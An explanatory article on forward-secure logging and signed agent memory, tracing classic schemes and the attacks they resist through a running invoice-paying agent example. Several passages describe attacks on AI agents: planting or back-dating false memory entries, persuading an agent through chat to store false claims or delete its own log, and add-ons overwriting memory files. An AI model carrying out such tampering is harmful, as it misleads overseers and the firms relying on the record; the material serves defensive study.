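# Forward-secure logging: which signed records survive the theft of an agent's signing key

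## What a signature on a memory entry proves, and what a stolen key undoes

Forward-secure logging is a method of keeping records on a computer that an intruder may one day control. The program that writes the records authenticates each one with a secret key. At short intervals, it computes a new key from the current one and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key, which can't be used to forge records from earlier intervals. Cryptographers developed the method in the late 1990s for audit logs, the files that record what happened on a machine and when. The same problem now arises with AI agents, many of which write down what they learn and act on those notes weeks later.

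*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. An agent's memory store is whatever it keeps between conversations, held as text files in some systems and in a searchable database in others. The software around the model copies entries from the store into the model's input, so a false entry can steer the agent long after someone planted it.

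The signer is the process that holds the secret key and authenticates each entry. The verifier checks the log later, on another machine. The break-in time is when an intruder gains control of the signer's machine and reads whatever secrets the signer holds at that moment.

Take an agent that pays invoices for a small firm. By the end of September its memory holds three entries:

| Entry | Date | Text |
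|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 September | Harlow Ltd's invoices go to the account ending 4417 |
| 2 | 9 September | Dana must approve any payment above €5,000 |
| 3 | 16 September | Dana approved €7,200 to Harlow Ltd |

The intruder breaks in on 5 October and wants entry 1 to show a different account. Altering the entry and keeping its September date probably won't attract attention, whereas adding a new entry dated 5 October might.

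### Hash, hash chain, MAC and signature

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its digest. The commonly used SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits. Changing 4417 to 4418 in entry 1 produces an entirely different digest, and nobody has found a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 digest or to find two texts with the same one. A verifier who wrote down the digest of entry 1 on 2 September can therefore tell whether the entry has changed since. But hashing requires no secret, so if the digest is stored in the same file as the entry, the intruder can edit the entry, hash it again and overwrite the digest.

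A hash chain ties the entries together by feeding each digest into the next. With $H$ for the hash function and $e_1, e_2, e_3$ for the entries:

$$h_1 = H(e_1), \quad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2), \quad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3)$$

The last value, $h_3$, now depends on every word of the log and on the order of the entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls from a separate machine, chains its audit rows this way and includes a routine that recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. This check catches an intruder who changes only entry 1, but not one who also recomputes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, which takes three calls to a public function. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that if someone with enough privileges rewrites the whole table, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with an anchor, a dated digest of the log stored where the signer's host cannot change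 it.

With a message authentication code, or MAC, the signer and the verifier share a secret key $k$, and the signer attaches to each entry a short tag that only a holder of $k$ can compute. HMAC, the usual construction, builds the tag from a hash function. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in long loops, combines the MAC with the chain by computing the tag on entry $j$ as $h_j = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(j, e_j, h_{j-1})$. Suppose someone without $k$ presents an altered log that passes the check. Everything before the first altered entry matches the genuine log, so the previous tag is genuine, and the forger must have produced a valid tag for an input that the signer never authenticated, which a sound MAC prevents. This argument covers edits and reordering but not truncation, the deletion of the newest entries. If entry 3 is removed, the remaining log still passes unless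 the verifier has a checkpoint showing that there were three entries.

A digital signature splits the key in two. The signer keeps a private key for signing, and anyone may have the public key that checks the result. This removes an awkward feature of the MAC, which is that whoever can check a tag can also forge one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes this route: the component that made a decision signs the record of it, an auditor checks the record against that component's public key, and a chain exposes removals and reordering. (Papers on agent memory often say "signed" for both techniques, including designs that use only a MAC.)

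### Why a static key fails

A static key stays the same for the life of the log. The proof just sketched assumes that the adversary lacks $k$, which is no longer true on 5 October. The intruder copies $k$ out of the signer's memory, writes a new entry 1 with the account ending 9023 and the date 2 September, computes its tag, and recomputes the tags on entries 2 and 3. Every tag passes the verifier's check. Each tag is exactly what the signer would have produced in September if the entry had read that way, so no test on the log alone can find the forgery. A digital signature with a static private key fails in the same way. Putting the date inside the authenticated text doesn't help, because the intruder chooses the date.

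The theft also makes unaltered entries untrustworthy. Once the verifier learns that the key was stolen, a valid tag on entry 2 no longer shows that the entry is genuine, since the intruder could have made that tag too.

For agent memory, Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, gives a current example of a static-key design. A signing service on the server tags each memory as the agent writes it:

$$\tau_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i \,\|\, \text{session\_id}_i \,\|\, \text{timestamp}_i)$$

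Here $K$ is the server's secret and $\|$ joins the pieces end to end. When the agent later searches its memory, the software drops every entry without a valid tag before the model sees it. Sharma proves that an outsider who can insert entries into the database but does not know $K$ produces a valid tag with probability at most $2^{-256}$. In tests on 15 invented company-policy questions, planted entries without tags misled the undefended agent in 93 to 100 per cent of cases and the protected agent in none. The second result is almost guaranteed, because the filter removes untagged entries. The proof assumes that the outsider cannot edit or delete existing entries. The tags would not reveal a deletion anyway, because each covers a single entry and nothing links them. More importantly, the proof does not apply to anyone who has $K$.

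Sharma's remedy for a compromised signing service is to change the key, every 30 to 90 days as routine or at least weekly to limit the exposure. Sharma acknowledges that changing the key invalidates every memory written before the change, so an agent on the weekly schedule would never have more than a week of usable memory. The operator could keep the old key to check old entries, but the same MAC key can also forge them, so anyone who stole it from the server could do so. Re-tagging the old entries under the new key preserves them, but then one key again authenticates the whole history. An evolving key avoids this problem because the signer erases the old value while the verifier, on another machine, can still compute it.

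### How agents log in practice

Most deployed agents protect their logs too weakly for the choice between a static and an evolving key to matter. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues compared four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) with operating systems. They found that most agents log to a simple JSON text file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. They rated protected system logging as absent in three of the four and partial in NemoClaw.

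They also attacked the agents' logs and memory files, and none of these attacks required stealing a key. In one test, an outsider with only a chat connection let a secret reach the session log and then asked the agent to delete the log's contents. This worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed on Nanobot. They counted an attack as successful if one of three attempts worked, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. The weakness doesn't seem specific to one language model, since the attack worked on IronClaw with all four models they tried. In another test, an add-on ran a script that overwrote the agent's memory file. This succeeded on every agent except IronClaw, where they judged the test not applicable.

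*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the month before, similarly found that only two of the approaches it reviewed kept tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records of any kind. Performance overhead hardly explains this, since the paper's own prototype, which checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The paper also proposes a scale for the integrity of agent records, which runs from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. The top grade covers both a log signed with a static key and a log whose September entries would survive the theft of October's key.

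### What cryptography can do for a log after a break-in

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a machine that keeps a log, that an attacker might compromise, and that only occasionally communicates with a trusted machine. Before presenting their scheme, Schneier and Kelsey set out three limits on what any scheme could achieve.

No security measure protects entries written after the break-in, because the attacker can make the machine write anything and sign it with whatever key it holds at the time. In the example, every entry from 5 October onwards is suspect.

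Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion. An intruder who controls the disk can erase all three entries, and a scheme can at most ensure that the verifier notices, provided the machine eventually makes contact. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disk or a printer. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

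The last limit is that forward-secure logging is unnecessary when the signer always has a fast, reliable channel to a safe machine, because it can send each entry there as it writes it. Schneier and Kelsey describe their technique as a trade-off between how often the machine is online and how often one expects a break-in. Many agents call a model over the network every few seconds and could presumably send log entries at the same time. For them, forward-secure logging protects only the entries not yet sent. It matters more for an agent that works offline for days or whose operator collects the logs in batches.

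Within those limits, a log should aim for forward integrity, which means that someone who holds the current key cannot forge or alter entries from earlier epochs undetected. An epoch is the interval, measured in time or entries, during which the signer uses one value of its key. *EmLog* (2017), a paper on logging for small devices, credits the formal notion to Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), first written in 1998. If the invoice agent's signer had changed its key every Monday and erased the old one, the intruder of 5 October would have held that week's key and none of September's. The intruder could have put the false account number into a new entry signed with an October key, but could not have put it into entry 1 undetected.

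Entries from the epoch of the break-in have no protection, so with weekly keys, a break-in on a Thursday leaves everything since Monday unprotected. The intruder can also read the whole log unless the signer encrypts it. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that forward integrity does not stop the intruder from cutting entries off the end. Protecting against deletion and reordering as well requires a stronger property, stream integrity, and additional mechanisms.

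Neither property makes a log complete. If a signer never records an action, the verifier cannot tell from the log that it is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

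### Three events that all go by the name of compromise

Reports of a "compromised" agent can mean quite different things, and a change of key helps with some of them and not with others.

The intruder may copy the key, which is the case described so far. A copied key works on any machine, and it keeps working after the operator has removed the intruder, until the verifier stops accepting it. Forward integrity directly addresses this case.

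The intruder may instead use the signer without seeing the key. Suppose the operator keeps $k$ in a hardware security module, a device that computes tags on request and does not release the key. An intruder on the host can still send it requests. If the module tags any text it receives, including any date in it, the intruder can back-date entry 1 as easily as a thief with a copy of the key could, but only while the access lasts. If the module adds a date from its own clock, or has already erased September's key, the back-dating fails. Sharma advises frequent rotation for a compromised signing service. This limits how long a copied key is useful, but it does little against an intruder who can still send requests, because the service will tag them with the new key.

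An attacker can also mislead the agent without stealing the key. Sharma tested this by talking to the agent through its normal interface until it wrote a false claim into its own memory, which the signing service then tagged. The false entry reached the pool of retrieved memories in all 150 trials, and without a defence the agent gave the attacker's answer in 65.3 per cent of them. The tags could not help because they were valid. A separate part of the design reduced the figure to 5.3 per cent by having the agent answer several times from random subsets of its memory and taking the majority verdict. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the general point that a signature proves some authorised component wrote the entry, but not that the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with permission to write can therefore also add false entries that carry valid signatures. An evolving key does not prevent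 this. If someone talked the invoice agent into recording the wrong account on 2 September, there is no break-in time to find, and a forward-secure log will preserve the false entry along with the true ones.

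## Changing a shared key after every entry or every epoch

Engineers still build on two designs from the late 1990s in which the signer and the verifier share a secret and the key changes over time. The signer replaces the key after every entry in Schneier and Kelsey's design, and at the end of every epoch in Bellare and Yee's.

The two pairs worked at about the same time. Schneier and Kelsey applied for a patent in July 1997 and presented their scheme in January 1998. According to *Bennet's Papers*, Yee's list of his publications, he and Bellare first set out forward integrity for audit logs in a technical report of November 1997. They published their definitions and proofs in 2003, in the proceedings of the Cryptographers' Track at the RSA Conference (CT-RSA 2003). The idea is slightly older than the report on audit logs. On his university home page, Yee traces the term "perfect forward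 integrity" to another of his 1997 reports, about mobile agents, programs that move from one host to another.

### Committing the first key to the verifier

Schneier and Kelsey's signer begins with a random key $A_0$, and the verifier needs a copy of it. The start-up takes four steps:

1. The signer writes a message containing $A_0$, the time and a certificate for its own public key. It signs the message and encrypts it so that only the verifier can read it.
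2. The signer makes this encrypted message the first entry of the log, together with an identifier for the log and a deadline for the reply. It does not store $A_0$ in readable form, since an intruder who found it could start a second log with the same key.
3. The verifier decrypts the message, checks the signature and the certificate, and returns a signed reply containing a digest of what it received.
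4. The signer records the reply as an entry and replaces $A_0$ with $A_1$. If no valid reply arrives before the deadline, the signer records an abnormal closing and ends the log.

Because of this exchange, an intruder can't delete the entire file and pretend that no log ever existed. Once the verifier holds $A_0$, a missing log is evidence of tampering. The intruder can't blame a lost reply either, because in that case the signer would have recorded an abnormal closing. The messages don't have to travel quickly. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which couriers carry both on diskettes.

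The start-up does assume that the signer's machine is still clean. Anyone who learns $A_0$ can compute every later key.

### Writing and closing the log

Let $D_j$ be the text of entry $j$ and $W_j$ a label for its type, such as "payment". The signer then does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current authentication key: $K_j = H(\text{"Encryption Key"}, W_j, A_j)$.
2. It encrypts the text, which gives $C_j = E_{K_j}(D_j)$, and extends the hash chain: $Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, C_j, W_j)$.
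3. It computes the tag $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$.
4. It stores $W_j$, $C_j$, $Y_j$ and $Z_j$ as the entry.
5. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(\text{"Increment Hash"}, A_j)$, and erases $A_j$ and $K_j$.

The last step provides the forward integrity, because anyone can compute $A_{j+1}$ from $A_j$, but computing $A_j$ from $A_{j+1}$ would require inverting the hash function.

The two quoted labels ensure that $K_j$ and $A_{j+1}$ differ, although both are derived from $A_j$. This lets the verifier give $K_j$ to an auditor, who can then read entry $j$ but can't compute $A_j$ and so can't forge the tag. $K_j$ also depends on the entry's type, which limits what the auditor can read. If an auditor who is allowed to read only payments falsely describes another entry as a payment, the key they receive won't decrypt it.

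Encryption suits an audit log better than an agent's memory, because an agent has to reread its notes and the signer can no longer read entry $j$ once it has erased $K_j$. To use the scheme for memory, an operator would have to skip the encryption, so that $C_j = D_j$, or keep a readable copy elsewhere. The authentication works the same way in either case.

To close the log, the signer writes a final record containing the time and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives afterwards finds no key and can't add entries. The intruder also can't cut the log short and close it at an earlier point, because the new closing record would need a key that the signer has already erased.

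### Five entries and a break-in after the fourth

Suppose the invoice agent's signer uses this scheme without encryption, with the start-up counted as entry 0. Entries 1 to 3 are the September entries about Harlow Ltd and Dana's approvals. On 30 September the agent adds entry 4, "Paid €7,200 to Harlow Ltd, account ending 4417". The intruder breaks in on 5 October, before the agent writes entry 5, and finds the four entries and one key.

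| Entry | Key for its tag | Can the intruder get the key? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $A_1$ to $A_4$ | No, the signer has erased them |
| 5 | $A_5$ | Yes, it is in the signer's memory |
| 6 onwards | $A_6, A_7, \ldots$ | Yes, by hashing $A_5$ |

To change the account number in entry 1, the intruder can recompute $Y_1$ to $Y_4$ without a secret. But the new values need new tags, and the keys for those tags are no longer on the machine.

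The intruder can also delete entry 4, which leaves a valid log of three entries. That log cannot be extended, because its next entry would be the fourth and would need $A_4$. If the intruder keeps the genuine entry 4, they can write a false entry 5 after it, because they hold $A_5$.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge in a footnote that entry 4 is also unprotected if the intruder arrives after the signer has stored it but before the signer has erased $A_4$.

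In the same passage they wrongly write that the intruder can't create new entries, either past ones or "future entries". This contradicts the first limit they set out at the start of their paper, that no measure protects entries written after the break-in. It also contradicts their conclusion, which gives as the main limitation that an attacker can take control and keep writing entries. The abstract of Schneier and Kelsey's patent correctly states that later entries "can not be trusted". The intruder of 5 October can't create a new entry 1, 2, 3 or 4, but can create any number of entries from entry 5 onwards.

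### Why the verifier must check every tag

Schneier and Kelsey describe the final check as a test of the hash chain and the last MAC. They reason that a correct MAC on one value of the chain authenticates all the entries before it. That is true only if the intruder doesn't have the key for the last MAC.

Suppose the intruder changes the account number in entry 1, recomputes $Y_1$ to $Y_4$, leaves the old tags unchanged, and appends an entry 5 with a tag made from $A_5$. The chain is now consistent and the last tag is valid, so the log passes the check. The forgery shows only in the tags on entries 1 to 4, which no longer match the chain.

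Ma and Tsudik described this attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* in 2008. In their scenario, an auditor reads the log while it is still on the signer's machine and asks the trusted machine to confirm only the last tag. They call it a delayed detection attack because the trusted machine will find the forgery later if it receives the whole log and checks every tag. They also note that Schneier and Kelsey never mention checking every tag, so a programmer who followed the 1998 paper exactly could build a verifier that accepts the false account number.

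Encryption would make the attack harder to exploit, because an intruder without $K_1$ would probably produce text that decrypts to gibberish. Plain-text memory entries don't have this accidental protection.

### One key per epoch

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, $A_j$ both authenticates an entry and produces the next key. Bellare and Yee separate these functions, and their central component is a forward-secure pseudorandom generator. An ordinary pseudorandom generator stretches a short random secret into a long series of bits that nobody can feasibly tell from random ones. A generator is forward-secure if its earlier output still looks random to someone who has stolen its current internal state.

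Write $S_i$ for the generator's state after epoch $i$'s key has been drawn, and $k_i$ for that key. At the start of the epoch, the signer computes

$$(k_i, S_i) = G(S_{i-1})$$

and erases $S_{i-1}$. It tags every entry of the epoch with $k_i$, using any ordinary MAC, and includes a sequence number in the authenticated text. When the epoch ends, it writes a marker stating how many entries the epoch contained, tags the marker with $k_i$ and erases the key.

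Suppose epochs last one minute and the invoice agent's host logs 14 events between 10:05 and 10:06. The signer numbers them 1 to 14 and writes a marker with the count 14 at 10:06:00. If an intruder later deletes event 9, the numbers jump from 8 to 10. If the intruder swaps two events, the numbers are out of order. If the intruder deletes events 13 and 14, the count in the marker no longer matches the number of events in the log.

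Without the numbers and the marker, the verifier would miss all three changes, as it would with Sharma's unlinked tags. The numbers and markers therefore turn forward integrity into stream integrity, at least for epochs that have ended. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme instead protects the order through the hash chain and a separate key for each position.

### The forgery game and its bound

Bellare and Yee define security with a game that lasts at most $n$ epochs. In each epoch the adversary may choose texts and receive the signer's tags on them, so the definition covers an outsider who has been feeding messages to an agent for weeks. The adversary chooses when to break in, and it then receives everything the signer holds at that moment. It wins if it can produce a valid tag for an earlier epoch on a text that the signer did not tag in that epoch.

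They prove that the chance of winning has an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{fsma}}(q,t) \le \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{fsprg}}(t_1) + n \cdot \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{ma}}(q,t_2)$$

- $\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{fsma}}(q,t)$ is the highest chance of winning for any adversary that obtains $q$ tags and computes for time $t$. The subscript stands for forward-secure message authentication.
- $\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{fsprg}}(t_1)$ measures how much better than guessing anyone can do, in time $t_1$, at telling the generator's earlier output from random bits after stealing its state.
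- $\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{ma}}(q,t_2)$ is the highest chance of forging a tag of the ordinary MAC under a single random key that nobody has stolen.
- The times $t_1$ and $t_2$ are slightly longer than $t$, because the proof runs the adversary inside another program.

The proof first replaces the generator's keys for the earlier epochs with truly random ones. The first term limits how much this can change the adversary's chance of winning, because a larger change would make the adversary too good a test for telling the generator's output from random bits. After the replacement, each earlier epoch has an independent random key, so a forgery in one of them breaks the ordinary MAC. Using the adversary to attack one particular MAC key requires guessing in advance which epoch the forgery will fall in. The guess is right with probability at least $1/n$, which gives the factor $n$.

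Because of this factor, changing keys more often slightly weakens the security bound. A signer that starts a new epoch every 100 milliseconds goes through about 315 million epochs a year, or roughly $2^{28}$. If the chance of forging under one key is at most $2^{-100}$, the second term is about $2^{-72}$. With one-minute epochs, it would be about $2^{-81}$. Both are negligible, and the true chance may be lower because the bound is only an upper limit.

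### Why the generator must not run backwards

A generator whose output looks random to an outsider may still be unsuitable for forward security. Bellare and Yee's example is alleged RC4, a once widely used cipher. (It is called "alleged" because RC4 was a trade secret until someone anonymously published code that appeared to be the same.) Its state is a shuffled table $S$ of the 256 possible byte values and two positions, $i$ and $j$. For each byte of output, the generator adds 1 to $i$, adds $S[i]$ to $j$, and swaps $S[i]$ with $S[j]$, with all sums taken modulo 256.

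Each of these operations is reversible. Someone who has the current state can recover the previous one by swapping the two table entries back, subtracting $S[i]$ from $j$, and then subtracting 1 from $i$. Repeating these steps recovers every byte the generator has produced. If a signer uses alleged RC4, an intruder who steals the current state can therefore recover all the old MAC keys, even if the signer erased each one.

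A one-way update avoids this problem, but a plain hash chain still does not quite meet Bellare and Yee's definition. KennyLoggings, a logger that runs inside the Linux kernel, uses such a chain. It tags each message under a key $K_i$ and then computes $K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$. Its designers claimed that Bellare and Yee's proof covered it, but in *Faster Yet Safer*, Hoang, Wu and Yuan identify a flaw in the design that voids the proof.

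The flaw is probably that $K_i$ is both used as the tag key and hashed to produce $K_{i+1}$. An intruder who holds $K_{i+1}$ can test any guess at $K_i$ by hashing it, so $K_i$ no longer looks random to that intruder. This gap in the proof doesn't lead to a practical attack, since nobody can search through all possible 128-bit keys. Hoang and colleagues say that a different proof can justify KennyLoggings. A new design can avoid the problem by deriving the tag key and the next state from the old state under separate labels, as Schneier and Kelsey do for encryption keys.

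### Truncation and rollback

An intruder has reason to truncate the log, because the newest entries may describe the attack. In a rollback, the intruder replaces the log with an older genuine copy, such as one from a backup. Every tag in the copy is valid, but the most recent entries are missing.

Ma and Tsudik say both 1990s schemes are open to truncation. No tag covers the whole file, so a verifier who doesn't know how many entries to expect can't tell if the last few are missing. They reject the remedy of having the signer write entries at a fixed rate, which would let the verifier work out the expected number from the clock. They argue that most systems log events when they happen, and that a fixed rate would waste computing time and storage.

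Bellare and Yee's markers provide something like a fixed rate by adding one short record per epoch. If the intruder deletes two whole epochs from the middle of the log, the markers for those epochs are missing and the gap is obvious. The markers don't help if the intruder deletes everything after 10:05 and the verifier doesn't know when the log should end.

The verifier can close most of this gap by sending the signer a random number to record as a new entry just before handing over the log. Hoang and colleagues mention a similar defence for loggers that keep one tag per entry, in which the signer tags a known message immediately before an audit. The number should be unpredictable. If the verifier sent the same text each time, an intruder could restore a copy of the log made just after the previous audit, which would already end with that text.

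Suppose a system has one-minute epochs, an intruder breaks in at 10:07:40 and deletes everything after 10:05, and the hand-over is at 11:00. The intruder holds the key for the minute that began at 10:07:00 and can compute all the later ones. The verifier's number has to go into the 11:00 epoch, and the log must contain a valid marker for every earlier minute. The intruder can make the markers from 10:07 onwards but not those for 10:05 and 10:06, so the verifier notices the deletion. In the per-entry example, an intruder who has deleted entry 4 would have to record the number as the new entry 4, and can't do so without $A_4$.

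An intruder can still alter entries from the epoch of the break-in. Suppose the log has nine entries since 10:07:00, including a warning at 10:07:31 about an unfamiliar login. The intruder deletes the warning, renumbers the other eight, tags them again with the key for that minute, and writes a marker with the count eight. When the verifier's number is added to the log at 11:00, every check passes. The fresh message proves only that whoever recorded it had a key that continues the log.

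Rollback is more serious if the backup contains the signer's secret state as well as the log. An intruder who finds the key for 20 September in a backup can compute every later key and write a new history from that date, complete with valid markers and the right answer to any fresh message. The verifier can detect this only by comparing the log with entries or digests it received earlier.

Aggregate tags, which combine the tags on all entries into one, offer another defence against truncation.

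### Choosing when to replace the key

Attackers often leave traces before they gain control, such as failed logins or crashed programs. Suppose the first trace appears in the log at 10:07:12 and the attacker gains control at 10:07:40. With one-minute epochs, all entries since 10:07:00 are exposed, including those from the 28 seconds of the attack. Bellare and Yee report a rate of one update every 100 milliseconds, which would leave at most the last tenth of a second exposed. The epoch should be shorter than the time between the first trace and the loss of control. Nobody knows that time in advance, so the sensible choice is the shortest epoch the system can sustain.

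| Signer replaces the key | Exposed by a break-in at 10:07:40 | Key updates per day |
|---|---|---|
| every hour | entries since 10:00:00 | 24 |
| every minute | entries since 10:07:00 | 1,440 |
| every 100 milliseconds | at most the last 0.1 seconds | 864,000 |
| after every entry | at most the entry the signer is writing | one per entry |

By this measure, replacing the key after every entry is best, but it has a weakness when the log is quiet. The invoice agent wrote entry 4 on 30 September and nothing more before the break-in on 5 October, so the signer held $A_5$ unchanged for those five days. The intruder can therefore write an entry 5 dated 2 October, "Dana confirmed that Harlow Ltd now uses the account ending 9023". The tag is valid and the date fits the order of the log. With one-minute epochs this forgery would fail, because it would need a key that the signer erased on 2 October.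 Per-entry keys protect the order of entries, while keys that change with the clock also limit how far back the intruder can date a new entry.

Ma and Tsudik allow the signer to update its key by time, by volume (every ten entries, for example) or by both, provided the two sides fix the rule when the log starts. A signer that replaced its key after every entry, and also every minute while there were no entries, would protect both the last entries before a break-in and the quiet period before it. Agents that write to memory only a few times a day seem to need the time-based updates most.

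Longer epochs used to have a speed advantage because some MACs need a relatively slow setup each time the key changes, and an epoch of a thousand entries needs that setup only once. Hoang and colleagues found that, with a new key for every message, KennyLoggings tags a 256-byte message in 362 nanoseconds and their own design, QuickLog, does so in 366. Either delay is negligible for an agent that writes an entry every few seconds.

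The slowdown is more noticeable on a busy server, where the kernel may log many events. KennyLoggings slows log-intensive programs by 8 to 11 per cent. To keep up, it computes 200,000 keys in advance and refills the store when it has used half of them. These keys belong to future entries, so stealing them doesn't compromise earlier ones. But Hoang and colleagues object to keeping 3.2 megabytes of secrets in memory, where an attacker may be able to learn some of them through a side channel (indirect evidence such as timing). QuickLog needs only 32 bytes of key material. Nitro, a more recent logger presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), keeps 48 bytes per processor core.

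Tags also take up space. Ma and Tsudik count 64 extra bytes per entry in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, from a 256-bit chain value and a 256-bit tag. KennyLoggings uses shorter tags, which add about 5 per cent to a typical log. Either amount is probably acceptable for an agent's memory, where an entry is a sentence or a paragraph.

### The cost of checking the log

The verifier recomputes the keys from the first one. To check entry $j$, it must first compute all the earlier keys, so the work grows in proportion to the entry's position in the log, as *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out. This hardly matters when the verifier reads the whole log from the beginning, because it uses each key as it reaches it. Hoang and colleagues measured 529 nanoseconds to verify a 256-byte message with KennyLoggings and 73 with QuickLog, so verifying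 a million such messages takes about half a second or less.

Checking a single entry can be slow. *Even More Practical Secure Logging* notes that, with frequent updates, computing the key for one epoch may take millions of hashes. After a year of 100-millisecond epochs, it would take about 315 million, or half a minute at ten million hashes a second. The verifier can shorten the wait by storing some of the intermediate keys, but it must then protect more secrets, each of which would let a thief forge any entry from that key's epoch onward.

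The same paper proposes arranging the keys in a tree. Each secret in the tree yields two others through a one-way function. The signer erases a secret once it has computed the next two, and keeps only those it needs for future epochs. The verifier holds the root secret and can follow the tree down to any epoch's key, which takes about 29 steps for 315 million epochs.

### The verifier can forge the log

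The more serious drawback of a shared key is that anyone who steals the verifier's secret can compute every key the signer has ever used. That secret is $A_0$ in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme and the generator's first state in Bellare and Yee's. An intruder who steals $A_0$ from the verifier and can also write to the log can change the account number in entry 1 and give every entry a valid tag, even if the signer's machine has carefully erased its old keys.

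Schneier and Kelsey suggest a partial remedy for when the verifier's machine isn't fully trustworthy. The signer announces in advance that the log will end at entry $N$. The verifier computes and stores $A_N$ and the encryption keys, then deletes $A_0$. Someone who then breaks into the verifier can read the log and forge its last entry, but can't forge the tags on earlier entries.

They call this solution imperfect, and it has another weakness. The verifier can now check only the last tag, and an intruder who broke into the signer before entry $N$ can compute $A_N$ by hashing forward. For a log in plain text, this brings back the attack that Ma and Tsudik described. The other solution they suggest is to split $A_0$ among several machines, so that some minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it. This avoids the problem, but the secret exists in one place again whenever the machines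 reassemble it.

The shared secret also limits the log's value as evidence to outsiders. An auditor who doesn't hold $A_0$ has to take the verifier's word on whether the tags are valid. If Harlow Ltd claims that the firm changed the account number itself, the firm can't settle the dispute by producing a log with valid tags, because anyone with the firm's copy of $A_0$ could have written that log the day before.

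## Signatures that anyone can check, and how they are combined

A shared key works well when one trusted machine does all the checking, but not when several people must be able to check the log without being able to forge it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, give the example of a listed company whose present and future shareholders should be able to audit its books. The company can't give them all the first key, because any of them could then rewrite the log. For the invoice agent, the readers might be the firm's accountant, its bank and Harlow Ltd.

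A log is publicly verifiable if anyone can check it without holding a secret that could forge it. Digital signatures provide this, and forward-secure signatures also change the private key over time. The hard part is keeping the public key the same while the private key changes. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) explains that a signer could instead register a new public key each time, but that this would require a trusted, publicly accessible place for the keys, which is difficult to update frequently.

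The same paper mentions a second use for forward security. A signer who regrets a document signed with a static key can leak that key on purpose and claim that a thief signed the document. If the signer uses an evolving key, the leak casts doubt only on signatures from the current epoch and later ones.

Public verifiability doesn't fully settle the dispute with Harlow Ltd. The accountant and the bank can no longer forge the log, but the firm once held the first private key and could have kept a copy. In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), John Kelsey wrote that digital signatures make cryptographic audit logs "far more practical" than his own design with Schneier, but that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. If the signer may be dishonest, the readers need a dated digest that the signer can't change.

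### Delayed detection

When an auditor reads a log under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine confirms only the last tag. The delayed detection attack exploits this. Ma and Tsudik work out how much of the log the attack affects and for how long.

Suppose the signer has uploaded the log to the trusted machine up to entry $a$, the intruder steals the key for entry $b$, and the auditor reads the log when it has reached entry $f$. The auditor then can't rely on any entry from $a+1$ to $f$, and the deception lasts at least until the next upload.

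Say the invoice agent's signer uploads its log on the 12th of each month. On 12 September the log contains entries 1 and 2. The intruder arrives on 5 October and changes entry 3 to read "Dana approved €72,000 to Harlow Ltd". The accountant reads the log on 8 October. The trusted machine confirms the last tag. The firm discovers the forgery on 12 October at the earliest, and by then the accountant may have acted on it.

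Ma and Tsudik say that Bellare and Yee's scheme has the same weakness. They also object that the trusted machine has to be online whenever someone wants to check a log, which makes it a single point of failure. An auditor could stop the attack by sending the machine the complete log each time, but would still depend on it. With signatures, auditors can check every entry themselves.

### A list of keys made in advance

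The simplest forward-secure signature needs no new mathematics. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, presented it in talks in 1997 and 1998. In *Two remarks on public key cryptology* (Anderson, 2002), he says that he had not published it because it seemed a minor footnote, and that he wrote it down because people had cited it and asked for a permanent record.

The signer prepares for $T$ epochs as follows:

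1. It generates a master key pair, and an ordinary key pair $(sk_t, pk_t)$ for each epoch $t$ from 1 to $T$.
2. It uses the master private key to sign a certificate $C_t = \mathrm{Sign}_{master}(t, pk_t)$ for each epoch. It then publishes the master public key and erases the master private key.
3. During epoch $t$, it signs each entry with $sk_t$ and attaches $pk_t$ and $C_t$.
4. When epoch $t$ ends, it erases $sk_t$.

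The verifier needs only the master public key. It uses this key to check the certificate, then uses $pk_t$ to check the signature on the entry.

With weekly epochs, the intruder who breaks in on 5 October finds the private keys for that week and every later week on the list, but none for September. The intruder can generate a new key pair and label it September's, but can't certify it without the master private key. If the signer had left that key on the machine, the list would offer no protection.

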